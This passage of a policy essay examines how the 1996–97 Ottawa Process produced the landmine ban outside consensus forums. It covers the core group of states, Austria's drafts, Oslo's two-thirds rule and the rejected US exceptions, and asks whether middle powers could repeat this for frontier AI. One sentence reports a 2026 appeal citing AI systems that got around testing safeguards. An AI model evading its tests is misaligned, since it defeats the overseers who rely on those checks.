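# The Ottawa Process for the Mine Ban Treaty as a Model for AI Treaty-Making

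## Why a landmine treaty is discussed as a model for AI

The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, is a convention that bans its members from using, stockpiling, producing or transferring anti-personnel mines. Representatives of 122 states (121 in a few early accounts) signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Fourteen months earlier, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had closed a conference in the same city by asking every government to return and sign such a ban by the end of 1997. According to Maslen and Herby's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998), the request surprised the governments present, and only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban by then. The Ottawa Process is the name for everything between Axworthy's speech and the signing. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* lists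 all three among the world's largest manufacturers of mines.

The treaty had more than 160 member states in early 2026, according to HillNotes' *Executive Summary* (2026), a publication of Canada's Library of Parliament, although five members that border Russia have recently left. Writers on arms control now discuss the treaty as a model for AI. A handful of companies in two countries build the most capable AI systems, and the governments of those countries have no agreement to limit them. The open questions are whether other states could use Canada's method to start a treaty without those two governments, and whether such a treaty would do any good.

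### The weapon

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off. The treaty's definition covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), a guide to the treaty from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), puts the usual charge at 10 to 250 grams of explosive and the pressure that detonates it at between half a kilogram and 50 kilograms, so a small child's step can set one off. Anti-vehicle mines hold kilograms of explosive and normally need 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure. The treaty doesn't cover them unless a person can also set them off by stepping on or walking into them.

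Soldiers aim and fire most weapons, so the harm mostly stops when they go home. A mine needs no one to fire it. It stays live after the army that laid it has left, and a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can. People were still finding mines from the Second World War, and sometimes dying from them, more than fifty years after it ended. Soldiers who laid mines in Cambodia usually kept no record of where they put them. The Canadian Encyclopedia gives an estimate of six million still in the ground there, and 65,000 Cambodians killed or injured since 1979, half of them children. Mines also close off farmland, grazing land and roads, which leaves a country with less land for producing food after a war.

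Armies blamed this on careless use, arguing that a professional force maps its minefields, fences them and clears them afterwards. The ICRC had military experts check that claim against 26 conflicts since the beginning of the Second World War. They found that armies had rarely used mines in line with the existing legal and military requirements, and that doing so in combat was extremely hard even for well-trained professional forces. If the finding is right, tighter rules on how to lay mines would have changed little, which is much of the reason the campaign asked for a ban.

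Landmines still kill and injure people. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Landmine Monitor, which tracks casualties, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. That count includes casualties from other explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, so it overstates the toll from mines alone.

### Two forums and the consensus rule

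In the mid-1990s, a government that wanted new rules on mines could take the matter to two established forums. One was the Conference on Disarmament (CD), the standing negotiating body in Geneva, which meets for 24 weeks a year in three sessions. Its chair passes to a new member every four working weeks in alphabetical order, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament meetings. The other was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes as a framework convention with separate protocols for separate kinds of weapon. Its Protocol II covers mines and booby-traps.

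Both work by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus" under Rule 18 of its rules of procedure.

*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, defines consensus as the absence of formal objection. This is a lower bar than unanimity, because a state can dislike half of a text, record its complaints and still let the text pass. But a single objection blocks a decision however many states support it, which is why critics call the rule a veto in practice. In January 2025, Canada complained to the Conference on Disarmament of "de facto vetoes".

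In the CD, members must agree by consensus on what to negotiate as well as on final texts, so a state that fears where talks on a subject might lead can prevent them from opening. Members have wanted different things (a treaty on material for nuclear weapons, a treaty abolishing the weapons, guarantees for states without them) and have never agreed on a programme that satisfies everyone. The CD has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. The last ones produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which states adopted only after Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where they can vote. Ebo and Prizeman add that several governments may share an objection that only one voices, and the rest can "hide behind" that government. An outsider reading the record would then underestimate the opposition.

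A few countries can block a treaty when its adoption requires consensus, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty on international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the final text. Some delegations argued that the overwhelming support for it should count as consensus anyway, but the president of the conference ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3.

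Governments still have reasons to keep the consensus rule. Disarmament directly affects states' security, and an agreement that well-armed states have accepted is more likely to change what they do. Sceptical military powers also attend CCW meetings partly because nobody there can outvote them. States sometimes observe consensus even where no rule requires it. Review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may adopt decisions by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but according to Ebo and Prizeman they have never done so, because most members think an outcome without consensus would be politically weak.

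The CCW's members reviewed Protocol II in 1995 and 1996, and in May 1996 they agreed on amendments that restricted mines without prohibiting them. By then, more than 40 states already favoured a complete ban. The amended text also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, which left room to argue that a mine with two purposes escaped the rules. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), a paper posted by Thailand's foreign ministry, points out that the United States, France and the United Kingdom at first preferred the CD. Any one of the CD's members could have held up a ban there indefinitely. Canada and its partners bypassed both bodies and negotiated at their own conferences, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed.

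### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty goes through several steps before it binds a state. States negotiate a text and then adopt it, which means they fix the final wording. They adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997. Governments then sign the treaty to show approval and an intention to join. Signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's provisions, but under international law a signatory must not do anything in the meantime that defeats the treaty's purpose. To be bound by the provisions, a state must ratify the treaty, which means giving formal consent by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General, usually after its parliament has had a chance to debate the matter. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified when they signed in Ottawa, but most signatories took longer.

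The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. Negotiators choose the threshold, which for the Mine Ban Treaty was 40 ratifications followed by a six-month wait. Burkina Faso was the fortieth state to ratify, in September 1998, and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. The ICRC called this the fastest entry into force ever for a multilateral arms treaty. States that join later can do so in one step, called accession, which replaces signature and ratification.

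Lawyers call a state that has completed these steps a state party, and the treaty binds only state parties. Leaving the consensus forums therefore had a drawback. A government that could have blocked a mine ban in the CD could not block one in Oslo, but it could decline to sign and, as far as the new treaty was concerned, go on making and laying mines. Consensus would not have fully solved this problem, since a state can let a text pass by consensus and then never join the treaty, but it does at least let the state help write terms that it might accept.

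### Frontier AI, and why the precedent appeals

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose means that the same system can do very different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract or helping to design a protein. The systems that count as frontier change as more capable ones are released, and the category has no clear boundary. There was no agreed difference between a "frontier" model, an "advanced" one and a "general purpose" one, according to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, written after governments met in Seoul in 2024 to discuss AI safety. The leading developers are in the United States and China.

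Any other government may regard these systems as dangerous but have no say over how companies elsewhere build them. Waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree may take a long time. The Ottawa Process looks like an alternative because a group of middle powers (states with diplomatic and economic weight that are not superpowers) wrote binding law without the strongest states.

The idea has gained some urgency since September 2026, when leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The text of their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to capable systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. Finland's sponsorship is awkward for anyone who wants to draw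 on the landmine case, because Finland is one of the five states that have just left the mine ban. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) notes that Finland's president justified the exit by pointing to Russia, which had never joined, and that a frontier AI agreement would face a similar problem with any powers that stayed out.

Not everyone who wants a treaty would begin with the middle powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits on the scale of AI training. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. An August 2026 analysis of national AI strategies in Just Security, a law and policy journal, also favours a treaty,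 but it remarks in passing that middle powers have little control over the most extreme risk in any event.

Those who look to Ottawa as a model tend to cite three features. The first is speed. The treaty took fourteen months from proposal to signature, compared with decades without a result in the Conference on Disarmament. The second is self-selected membership, which means that only states that accept a treaty's aim in advance can vote in the negotiations. At Oslo, states had to endorse a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban to participate fully, and the others attended as observers. The third is humanitarian framing, which means arguing for a ban based on the harm a weapon does to people rather than on the military balance. Kamnerdrat credits non-governmental organisations with turning landmines from a weapon that armies called necessary into one that was taboo, and sees this as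 a major lesson for people now working on AI.

The main doubt about the model is that landmines and frontier AI differ in who holds them and how useful they are. Mines are cheap, and armies all over the world held them, so many signatories had something to give up. Finland alone destroyed more than a million after it joined in 2012. A few companies in two countries hold frontier AI, and most of the governments that might sign a treaty on it have no such systems of their own to renounce. The ICRC could argue that the harm mines did to people far outweighed their limited military value, and enough defence ministries came to agree. Frontier AI has uses in nearly every trade and science as well as in war, and its worst harms are forecasts, whereas surgeons in Cambodia were treating mine injuries every week.

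Ebo and Prizeman make a related distinction in a footnote. They suggest that flexible voting rules could plausibly win broad support for certain norms of humanitarian law, the field to which the mine ban belongs. Measures on the possession of nuclear weapons, however, need the consent of the states that possess them, and few of those states are likely to join a measure adopted without it. The footnote is about weapons, but a good part of the disagreement over the landmine precedent is about which of these two cases frontier AI resembles more.

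## How the treaty was negotiated outside the usual forums, 1996–1997

### From the CCW to Axworthy's deadline

On 3 May 1996, the CCW's members amended its mine protocol to forbid anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. The amended protocol also forbids mines fired or dropped from a distance, unless those mines destroy and deactivate themselves. States may not transfer either type, and the rules now cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Naidoo and McMillin (1997) write in *Towards Ottawa* that governments could still make and store mines, and that one with a large stockpile could sell it to an army or a rebel force in another conflict. They also argue that by spelling out when an army may lay mines, the protocol made the weapon more legitimate. The members did not plan to review the protocol again until 2001.

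Before the delegates went home, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states later in the year to work out a strategy. The meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October. Maslen and Herby, who later sat in the ICRC's delegation at the Oslo negotiations, count 50 states as full participants and 24 as observers. The full participants included the United States, France, the United Kingdom and, less predictably, Iran. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea came as observers, and China is on neither list.

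According to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*, 48 of the states present agreed to a declaration calling for a binding ban at the earliest possible date. Signing it did not commit a government to anything in particular. Axworthy then added the end-of-1997 deadline in his closing speech. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group that attended, recalls that few people there had expected agreement on a new treaty.

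The president of the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, immediately backed Axworthy. Nobody could expect the Conference on Disarmament to open and finish a negotiation in fourteen months, so a government that accepted Axworthy's deadline had more or less accepted that the talks would happen somewhere else.

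### The vote at the United Nations

The General Assembly took up the matter that autumn. Canada and the United States jointly proposed the draft resolution, and United Nations records show that the United States introduced it in committee. Cuba submitted late amendments on states' right to self-defense. The American delegate, Inderfurth, had the committee postpone its vote to deal with them, and conceded that they looked attractive on the surface. The committee vote was 141 to none, with 10 abstentions, according to the United Nations record.

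The full Assembly adopted the text on 10 December 1996 as resolution 51/45S. It urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban on the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and to complete the negotiation as soon as possible. The vote was 155 to none with 10 abstentions, according to a United Nations (1996) press release from the same day and the United Nations library's table of resolutions, although Maslen and Herby put it at 157 to none. The ten abstaining states were Belarus, China, Cuba, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Syria and Turkey, the same ten that had abstained in committee.

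The 155 governments that voted for the resolution did not necessarily support the Ottawa Process. The passage calling for an agreement set no date and named no forum, so a government could vote for it and then press for talks in the Conference on Disarmament (CD), as the United States did within months.

### The core group

A handful of governments began meeting informally after Ottawa to plan the negotiation. Membership of this core group seems to have been loose, as *Adoption of the Convention*, a history on the treaty's website, gives two lists. The shorter one has ten members: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. The longer one adds Angola, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Germany and Nicaragua, and Colombia joined towards the end of the winter.

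The states leading the process divided the work among themselves. Canada hosted the two Ottawa conferences that opened and closed the process. Austria drafted the treaty and hosted the first meeting of experts, chaired by its diplomat Thomas Hajnoczi. Germany hosted a meeting on verification and wrote an options paper for it. Belgium hosted the large political conference in June 1997, and Norway hosted the negotiating conference in Oslo in September. South Africa hosted a conference of African states in May and provided the chairman for the Oslo conference. The Philippines and the ICRC hosted a seminar for Asian defence analysts. Mexico did much of its work in Geneva, where it helped keep landmines off the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament.

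The other members are harder to identify with a single role. The Swiss president issued a joint appeal with South Africa's president during the Oslo talks. The Netherlands included a campaigner in its Oslo delegation, as did Austria, Canada and Australia. Ireland argued alongside Mexico that the treaty's preamble should not present the ban as a complement to work in the Conference on Disarmament.

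Each host convened its own meeting and presumably paid for it, so the process needed neither a UN mandate nor a UN budget. Six of the ten core members were European. The other four were disproportionately important, partly because a European host would have looked odd for the African and Asian regional meetings.

Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, gives more weight to Axworthy than to the group, comparing him with Tsar Nicholas II, who called the Hague peace conference of 1899. Rutherford argues that a weapons ban of this kind needs a political leader of some standing to start it and keep pushing. Two cases a century apart are weak evidence, though it is hard to see who else would have set a date in October 1996.

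### One government holds the pen

Within weeks of Axworthy's speech, Austria had circulated a complete draft treaty through its embassies. The draft borrowed heavily from the amended CCW protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. Governments could therefore spend the first meeting commenting on a full text instead of deciding what a treaty might contain.

After that, governments commented on each draft, and Austria decided which comments to accept and issued a new version. It published the second draft on 14 March 1997. On 28 April it sent a further text to the core group, and by 14 May it had incorporated their revisions into the third draft. Formal negotiation came only at Oslo, when the structure of the treaty had already been on paper for ten months. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, a report for the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, counts at least 57 amendments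 tabled there.

The changes from draft to draft, which Maslen and Herby set out in detail, show what Austria was prepared to give away.

| Subject | First draft, November 1996 | Second draft, March 1997 | Text adopted at Oslo, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destroy stockpiles | 1 year, with a possible 1-year deferral | 3 years, no deferral | 4 years |
| Time to clear mines from the ground | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 10 years for minefields, no deadline elsewhere | 10 years for all mined areas, with extensions of up to 10 years at a time |
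| Ban on use | Prohibited because mines are "deemed to be excessively injurious" and indiscriminate | A plain promise never to use them | Same as second draft |
| Prosecution | Every state must be able to try people who kill or seriously injure with mines in war, wherever it happened | Each state punishes violations by persons or on territory under its control | Largely the same as second draft |
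| Reservations (opt-outs from single clauses) | None allowed | None allowed | None allowed |

Austria relaxed the deadlines because governments said they could not meet them. Badly mined countries might need decades to clear their land, and a five-year limit would have put them in breach through no fault of their own. Austria also dropped the words about excessive injury after several governments objected that they made past users of mines into lawbreakers. The prohibitions became, if anything, stricter, since the second draft removed the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. In effect, governments accepted a ban with no opt-outs in exchange for more time and an easier legal duty to prosecute, though no one described it as a bargain.

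Negotiators kept the threshold at 40 ratifications despite pressure to lower or raise it. The ICRC reminded delegates that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 had needed only two. Some governments wanted more than 40 because they did not want to give up a weapon when few others had.

### Vienna, Bonn and Brussels

Representatives of 111 governments met in Vienna on 12–14 February 1997 to discuss the first draft. They split about evenly on whether to keep the CCW's definition of a mine. They also disagreed over verification, the inspections and other checks on whether states were complying. Some thought a humanitarian treaty needed little verification, while others saw it as a disarmament treaty that needed a lot. The ICRC advised them to get as much verification as they could without delaying the ban. Germany hosted talks on the dispute in Bonn on 24–25 April, which 121 countries attended, but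 the two camps' positions changed little.

The regional meetings produced no text. The Organisation of African Unity held a meeting of African experts at Kempton Park, South Africa, on 19–21 May. Most participants supported the Ottawa Process, and the ICRC added six African states to its list of governments in favour of a total ban. Baltic countries met in Sweden at the end of May. Turkmenistan hosted a Central Asian conference in June, after which its foreign minister announced the country's firm support. Seven months later, Turkmenistan became the fourth state to ratify the treaty. The Manila seminar followed the Central Asian conference in July.

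The Brussels conference of 24–27 June tested how many governments would commit themselves. Maslen and Herby count 156 states present (the treaty's website gives 154), and all accounts agree that 97 had signed the Brussels Declaration by the end. The declaration named three essential elements of a treaty: a comprehensive ban on use, stockpiling, production and transfer; the destruction of stockpiled mines and of mines already removed from the ground; and international help with clearance in affected countries. It also sent Austria's third draft to Oslo as the text for negotiation and repeated the end-of-1997 deadline.

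Attendance had doubled, from 74 states at the first Ottawa conference to 156 in Brussels, but 59 of the 156 left without signing the declaration. The declaration mattered more than the attendance because of how Norway used it next.

### The rival track in the Conference on Disarmament

While the core group met, the United States and other governments tried to open talks on mines in the CD. Russia and Finland were still arguing for the CD at the end of the Oslo conference, as were France and Belgium, which supported both tracks. Naidoo and McMillin observe that the CD appealed to states that saw mines mainly as a security matter. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, written just after Oslo, adds that it also appealed to governments that disliked fixed deadlines for destroying mines.

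There was a reasonable case for negotiating in the Conference on Disarmament, which had recently negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and whose 61 members included China and Russia. American officials often pointed out that more than half of those members had not committed to signing at Ottawa, and that those states accounted for at least half of the world's "historical activity" with anti-personnel mines. But Angola and Mozambique, two of the most heavily mined countries in the world, were not members.

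The CD never began negotiating on mines. In 1997 a group of non-aligned countries led by Mexico refused to put mines on the agenda, saying that nuclear disarmament should come first, and the consensus rule allowed them to block negotiations. Rutherford reports that Mexico also objected because it preferred the Ottawa Process and feared that a ban would take longer in the CD. Canada said in Geneva that it supported taking up mines in the CD, without fixing a date, but sources close to Canada told Velin that Ottawa wanted a deadlock, at least until its own treaty was finished.

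A leading member of the core group used the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva to block a competing effort there. This was effective but a little awkward, since the core group was building a process elsewhere to escape that rule. Short accounts of the process tend to imply instead that the CD simply failed by itself.

It is unclear how much was lost by bypassing the Conference on Disarmament (CD). John Campbell, the Australian ambassador whom the CD had appointed to sound out its members on landmines, found most support for a step-by-step approach that would begin with imports, exports and transfers. Observers did not expect the CD to get beyond a ban on transfers, if it got that far. According to The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval*, the United States also planned to begin by seeking an end to exports from the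 largest producers. An export ban would have done nothing about the mines armies had already stockpiled or laid.

### Who could vote at Oslo, and how

Norway announced draft rules for the negotiating conference as soon as the Brussels meeting ended. Two of them shaped everything that followed.

The membership rule gave a vote only to states that had endorsed the Brussels Declaration. Other states attended as observers, alongside the UN, the ICRC and the ICBL. States could still endorse the declaration after June, as Australia did in mid-August. No government was excluded by name, but each had to state in writing that the treaty should be a comprehensive ban before it could vote.

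The other was the two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Norway took this rule from the conference that negotiated the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and Maslen and Herby call it a return to the traditional way of making humanitarian law. Rutherford agrees that consensus is the newer practice. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 voted, and most of their votes were not unanimous. Consensus became normal during the Cold War, when neither bloc was willing to be outvoted.

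Velin's lists for the Oslo conference show 90 full participants and 32 observers. According to a campaigner's account from Human Rights Watch, 89 states adopted the treaty, which fits if the ninetieth participant was the United States. With 89 states voting, a proposal needed 60 votes for a two-thirds majority, so 30 states could block it, whereas under consensus a single state could. A government that wanted to write an exception into the treaty therefore needed 60 votes, and if it didn't get them, it could not hold up the text by itself.

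African states were the largest regional bloc in favour of a ban without exceptions. Velin writes that they were numerous enough on their own to deny any concession a two-thirds majority. This is a slight overstatement, because her list of participants includes only 26 African states, four short of the 30 needed to block. They could easily have found four more votes, since Mexico, Norway, Canada and Austria were also taking part.

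The membership rule probably mattered as much as the voting rule. If the 32 observers had also had votes, 122 states would have been voting, with 82 needed to adopt the treaty and 41 able to block it. If every observer had opposed the treaty, they would have needed nine allies among the participants to block it. At least seven participants had sympathised with some American demands or had doubts of their own: Australia, Germany, Japan, Kuwait, Spain, Venezuela and the United States itself. This is a pessimistic case, since some observers were friendly. One delegate told Velin that his country was very close to signing and was waiting to see what its neighbours did. Even so, a two-thirds vote in an open conference would have been much closer.

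### Selebi's conference

The conference opened on 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, the best-known supporter of a ban. The delegates elected Jakob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador in Geneva, as president by acclamation. According to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*, they adopted the rules of procedure by consensus, including a rule that allowed them to make decisions without consensus.

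Selebi split the work between the plenary, a committee of all participants, and small groups for particular problems, called Friends of the Chair. He never called a vote. One participant told Velin that the chair and his Friends could decide where the majority of views lay and did not have to find a consensus. Rutherford thinks the possibility of a vote discouraged attempts to weaken the ban, because a delegation had to know it could win over many others before a proposal was worth making. Nobody can test that directly, since no vote took place, but it fits the American decision to withdraw before one could.

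He was blunt with the press as well. When reporters kept asking about Washington, he complained that "CNN is always putting the world as if it has one capital." He told them to look at what the treaty meant to the hundred or so countries supporting it. He also said South Africa would not support anything in the CD, the rival track, that was inconsistent with a total ban. Maslen and Herby credit his skill and determination for the conference finishing before its full three weeks were up. They were members of the ICRC's delegation and hardly neutral about the result, but the dates support their account.

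According to the Human Rights Watch account, campaigners had arrived fearing "death by a 1000 tiny cuts", meaning a series of small amendments that would each be tolerable but would together ruin the text. The account also describes the final treaty as stronger than the draft, which is true of the help promised to mine victims but less true of the deadlines.

### What the United States asked for

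The United States had stayed out of the drafting and announced only on 18 August, two weeks before the Oslo conference, that it would take part. American officials said at the same time that they would need substantial changes before they could sign, although Norway's rule required full participants to support the Brussels Declaration and its comprehensive ban. Rutherford describes the changes they sought as a take-it-or-leave-it package of five linked demands. Three concerned the ban itself, and the other two, tougher verification and a right to withdraw in a national emergency, concerned how the treaty would operate.

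The first of those was an exception for Korea, where mines were part of the defences against the North. The proposed wording didn't name Korea, but it would have exempted activities in support of a United Nations command wherever such a command had concluded an armistice, which was true only there. Delegates discussed it at length, inside and outside the hall, and rejected it. They were also refusing other exceptions, including Venezuela's request to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and granting one government an exception would have made it hard to deny another. Patrick Leahy, an American senator who supported a ban, opposed his own government on this point, arguing that a treaty that works by stigmatising a weapon "cannot have different standards for different nations."

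The United States also wanted to keep its mixed systems, which are packs dropped from the air that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. Naidoo and McMillin put the number of anti-personnel mines in these systems at a million, all of a "smart" type that destroys itself after a time. To protect them, the United States tried to change a definition. The treaty permits anti-handling devices, which set off an anti-tank mine when somebody tampers with it, and the draft defined such a device as part of the mine, linked to it, attached to it or placed under it. The United States asked to add the words "or near", so that an anti-personnel mine lying close to an anti-tank mine would have counted as an anti-handling device and been legal.

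Other delegations asked how close an anti-personnel mine had to be to an anti-tank mine to count as "near" it. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow." The more serious problem was that the definition would apply to everyone, so any country that joined could have kept its anti-personnel mines by laying them beside anti-tank mines.

The last American demand was for time, at first as a delay before the treaty took effect. When the Korean exception seemed lost, the delegation dropped that request and asked instead to defer certain provisions for nine years, during which the United States could have kept stockpiling mines in Korea. This demand came closest to succeeding. Japan also wanted states to be allowed to defer their obligations. Late one night Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned President Clinton to discuss dropping every American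 demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the firmest pro-ban governments immediately denounced the idea. Most delegations, especially those from heavily mined countries, wanted an early ban.

Accounts differ on how this ended. The Arms Control Association says the other states rejected the American proposals, including the deferral. Maslen and Herby say the conference considered a general transition period that any state could use, the United States did not think the wording was enough to let it join early, and the matter lapsed. Both accounts may be right. Velin describes the minimum American demands as some combination of exceptions for Korea and the mixed systems and a right to withdraw if attacked, along with a long deferral period. A deferral alone would not have met them.

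The plenary met at noon on 16 September to settle the text, and the United States asked for a 24-hour suspension for more consultations, which the conference granted. The US delegation could not find the votes, so it withdrew its proposals and said it could not sign. The plenary agreed on the text without it at noon on 17 September and formally adopted the treaty the next morning. Clinton later said that his government had "implored" the conference to grant the exceptions it needed, and that his main reason for refusing to sign was the safety of American troops abroad. Axworthy commented that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

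### The signing

In September, estimates of how many states would sign in Ottawa ranged from 70 to just over 100. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the date of every signature, which explains why some accounts give 121 signatories and others 122. In Ottawa, 82 states signed on 3 December 1997 and 39 on 4 December, for a total of 121. Kenya became the 122nd on 5 December, after the treaty had moved to UN headquarters in New York.

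The Human Rights Watch account attributes the jump from 89 states to 122 to the Nobel Peace Prize, which the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won on 10 October. The prize probably helped, and campaigners found that ministers were now willing to meet them. But the figure of 89 understates earlier support, because 97 states had already signed the Brussels Declaration in June, and others had attended Oslo as observers without opposing the treaty.

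### Did it exclude the states that mattered?

The obvious objection to this process is that a weapons treaty ought to bind the states that make and use the weapon, and the core group had designed the negotiations so that those states had little say. China, Russia and India had played key roles in the CCW talks, but none was a participant at Oslo. The Arms Control Association noted that nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no landmine problem of their own. A senior source told Velin that the loose wording on definitions and verification "tells others to go away". At Brussels, Australia had warned that the treaty might become a "permanent partial solution", and Russia, observing at Oslo, said that nobody could consider it universal.

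Supporters answered procedural objections by saying that the process was "open to all, but hostage to no-one", a phrase Naidoo and McMillin quote. That answer is fair on procedure, but it doesn't help much with a government whose military planning ruled out accepting the entry condition.

Their better answer was that, with the Korean exception and the words "or near", the treaty would have allowed its most powerful member to keep a million mines and shown every other army how to do the same. The concessions would not have brought in anyone else either. Delegates at Oslo said privately that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, however far the conference went to please Washington. At Vienna, the ICRC added that two major powers had voted against the ban on expanding bullets in 1899 and a number of states had taken decades to ratify the 1925 ban on poison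 gas, yet the great majority of states had observed both. Those are two favourable examples, and in 1997 it was a guess whether a mine ban would be observed as widely.

The answer is weakest on the deferral. Nine years from the treaty's entry into force would have ended in 2008, and the United States would then have been under the same ban as everyone else. A deferral alone would have delayed the ban without making it meaningless, and Chrétien evidently thought it worth a telephone call to the president. The main argument against it is the evidence that Washington wanted more than a delay.

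The refusal to change the treaty for the United States did not stop the other hesitant governments from signing. Velin had listed Japan, Spain and Venezuela as states that might not sign, and Australia as undecided. The Arms Control Association had considered Greece unlikely to sign. All five signed in Ottawa on the first day, accepting terms that the United States had rejected eleven weeks earlier.

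## How campaigners turned a military question into a humanitarian one

In January 1994, military experts from a number of countries met at the ICRC's invitation to discuss anti-personnel mines. They agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative and that their own forces used it responsibly. They blamed irregular fighters in civil wars for most of the casualties. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), which describes the meeting, adds that governments made much the same argument in the CCW talks, usually because their defence ministries insisted, and that most saw no need to produce evidence. By September 1997, when the Oslo conference met, 89 governments had agreed to give the weapon up. In the years between, campaigners had worked to shift the debate towards the harm mines did to people who lived among them, and had also challenged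 the military case for mines.

### The campaign and the Red Cross

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Anti-personnel landmines*, a teaching text, lists them as the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights from the United States; Medico International from Germany; Handicap International from France; and the Mines Advisory Group from Britain. Most worked on medicine, human rights or relief, and they encountered mines while helping countries recover from civil wars.

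Campaigners wanted a ban because clearance could not keep up with the laying of new mines. A mine that sold for $3 cost between $200 and $1,000 to remove. In 1994, UN deminers removed about 85,000 mines, while armies and militias laid an estimated two to five million new ones, or at least 23 for each one removed.

The ICRC came to the same view through its surgeons, who were treating more and more mine injuries. Its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for a worldwide ban in February 1994. From 1995 the ICRC ran a public campaign, which was new for an organisation that usually works discreetly. *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines* puts the campaign's potential audience at more than 700 million people.

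The ICBL could publicly attack a particular government's position. The ICRC mostly could not, because it has to remain neutral to reach victims on every side of a war. But it had a network of professional officers who worked with armed forces on the laws of war, and Maslen and Herby point out that this gave it access to defence ministries that campaigners often lacked.

### Counting the victims

According to Kamnerdrat, governments had a near monopoly on military information about mines before the campaign. Campaigners broke it by publishing information of their own. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights used field work in Cambodia to show that civilians made up the vast majority of casualties, and they presented mines as a public health crisis.

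The most solid figures were local. A survey of Zimbabwe's old border minefields, funded by the European Community, found that mines had killed at least 66 people and maimed an estimated 402 since 1980. They had also killed some nine thousand cattle, which were often a farmer's life savings. The surveyors warned that they might have undercounted by as much as 40 per cent. In Mozambique, a clearance team spent three months in the village of Mapulenge and found four mines. The village was the centre of a community of about 10,000 people, who had stayed away for four years because it was said to be heavily mined.

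The worldwide figures were much rougher. The usual estimate of 2,000 victims a month came from a 1994 US State Department report, and the ICRC thought about 900 of them died. Accounts differ on who the victims were. The ICRC's *Basic Facts* says women and children made up over a third of casualties in some countries, while according to the EU consortium's text, children alone were about half of all victims.

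The ICRC also quoted a UN projection that clearing the mines already laid would take 1,100 years and cost $33 billion. The time estimate seems to come from little more than dividing the number of mines by the number cleared each year. The State Department estimated that 84 million mines were in the ground, and clearing 85,000 a year would take almost a thousand years. The projection shows how few mines were being cleared in 1994, but it was a weak forecast of how long clearance would take.

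The campaign's main claim was that most victims were civilians, and that most of them stepped on a mine after the fighting had ended. This claim did not depend on these totals, and anyone who doubted it could visit a hospital in Phnom Penh. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, has had to argue from anticipated harm, as Kamnerdrat notes.

### Checking the military case

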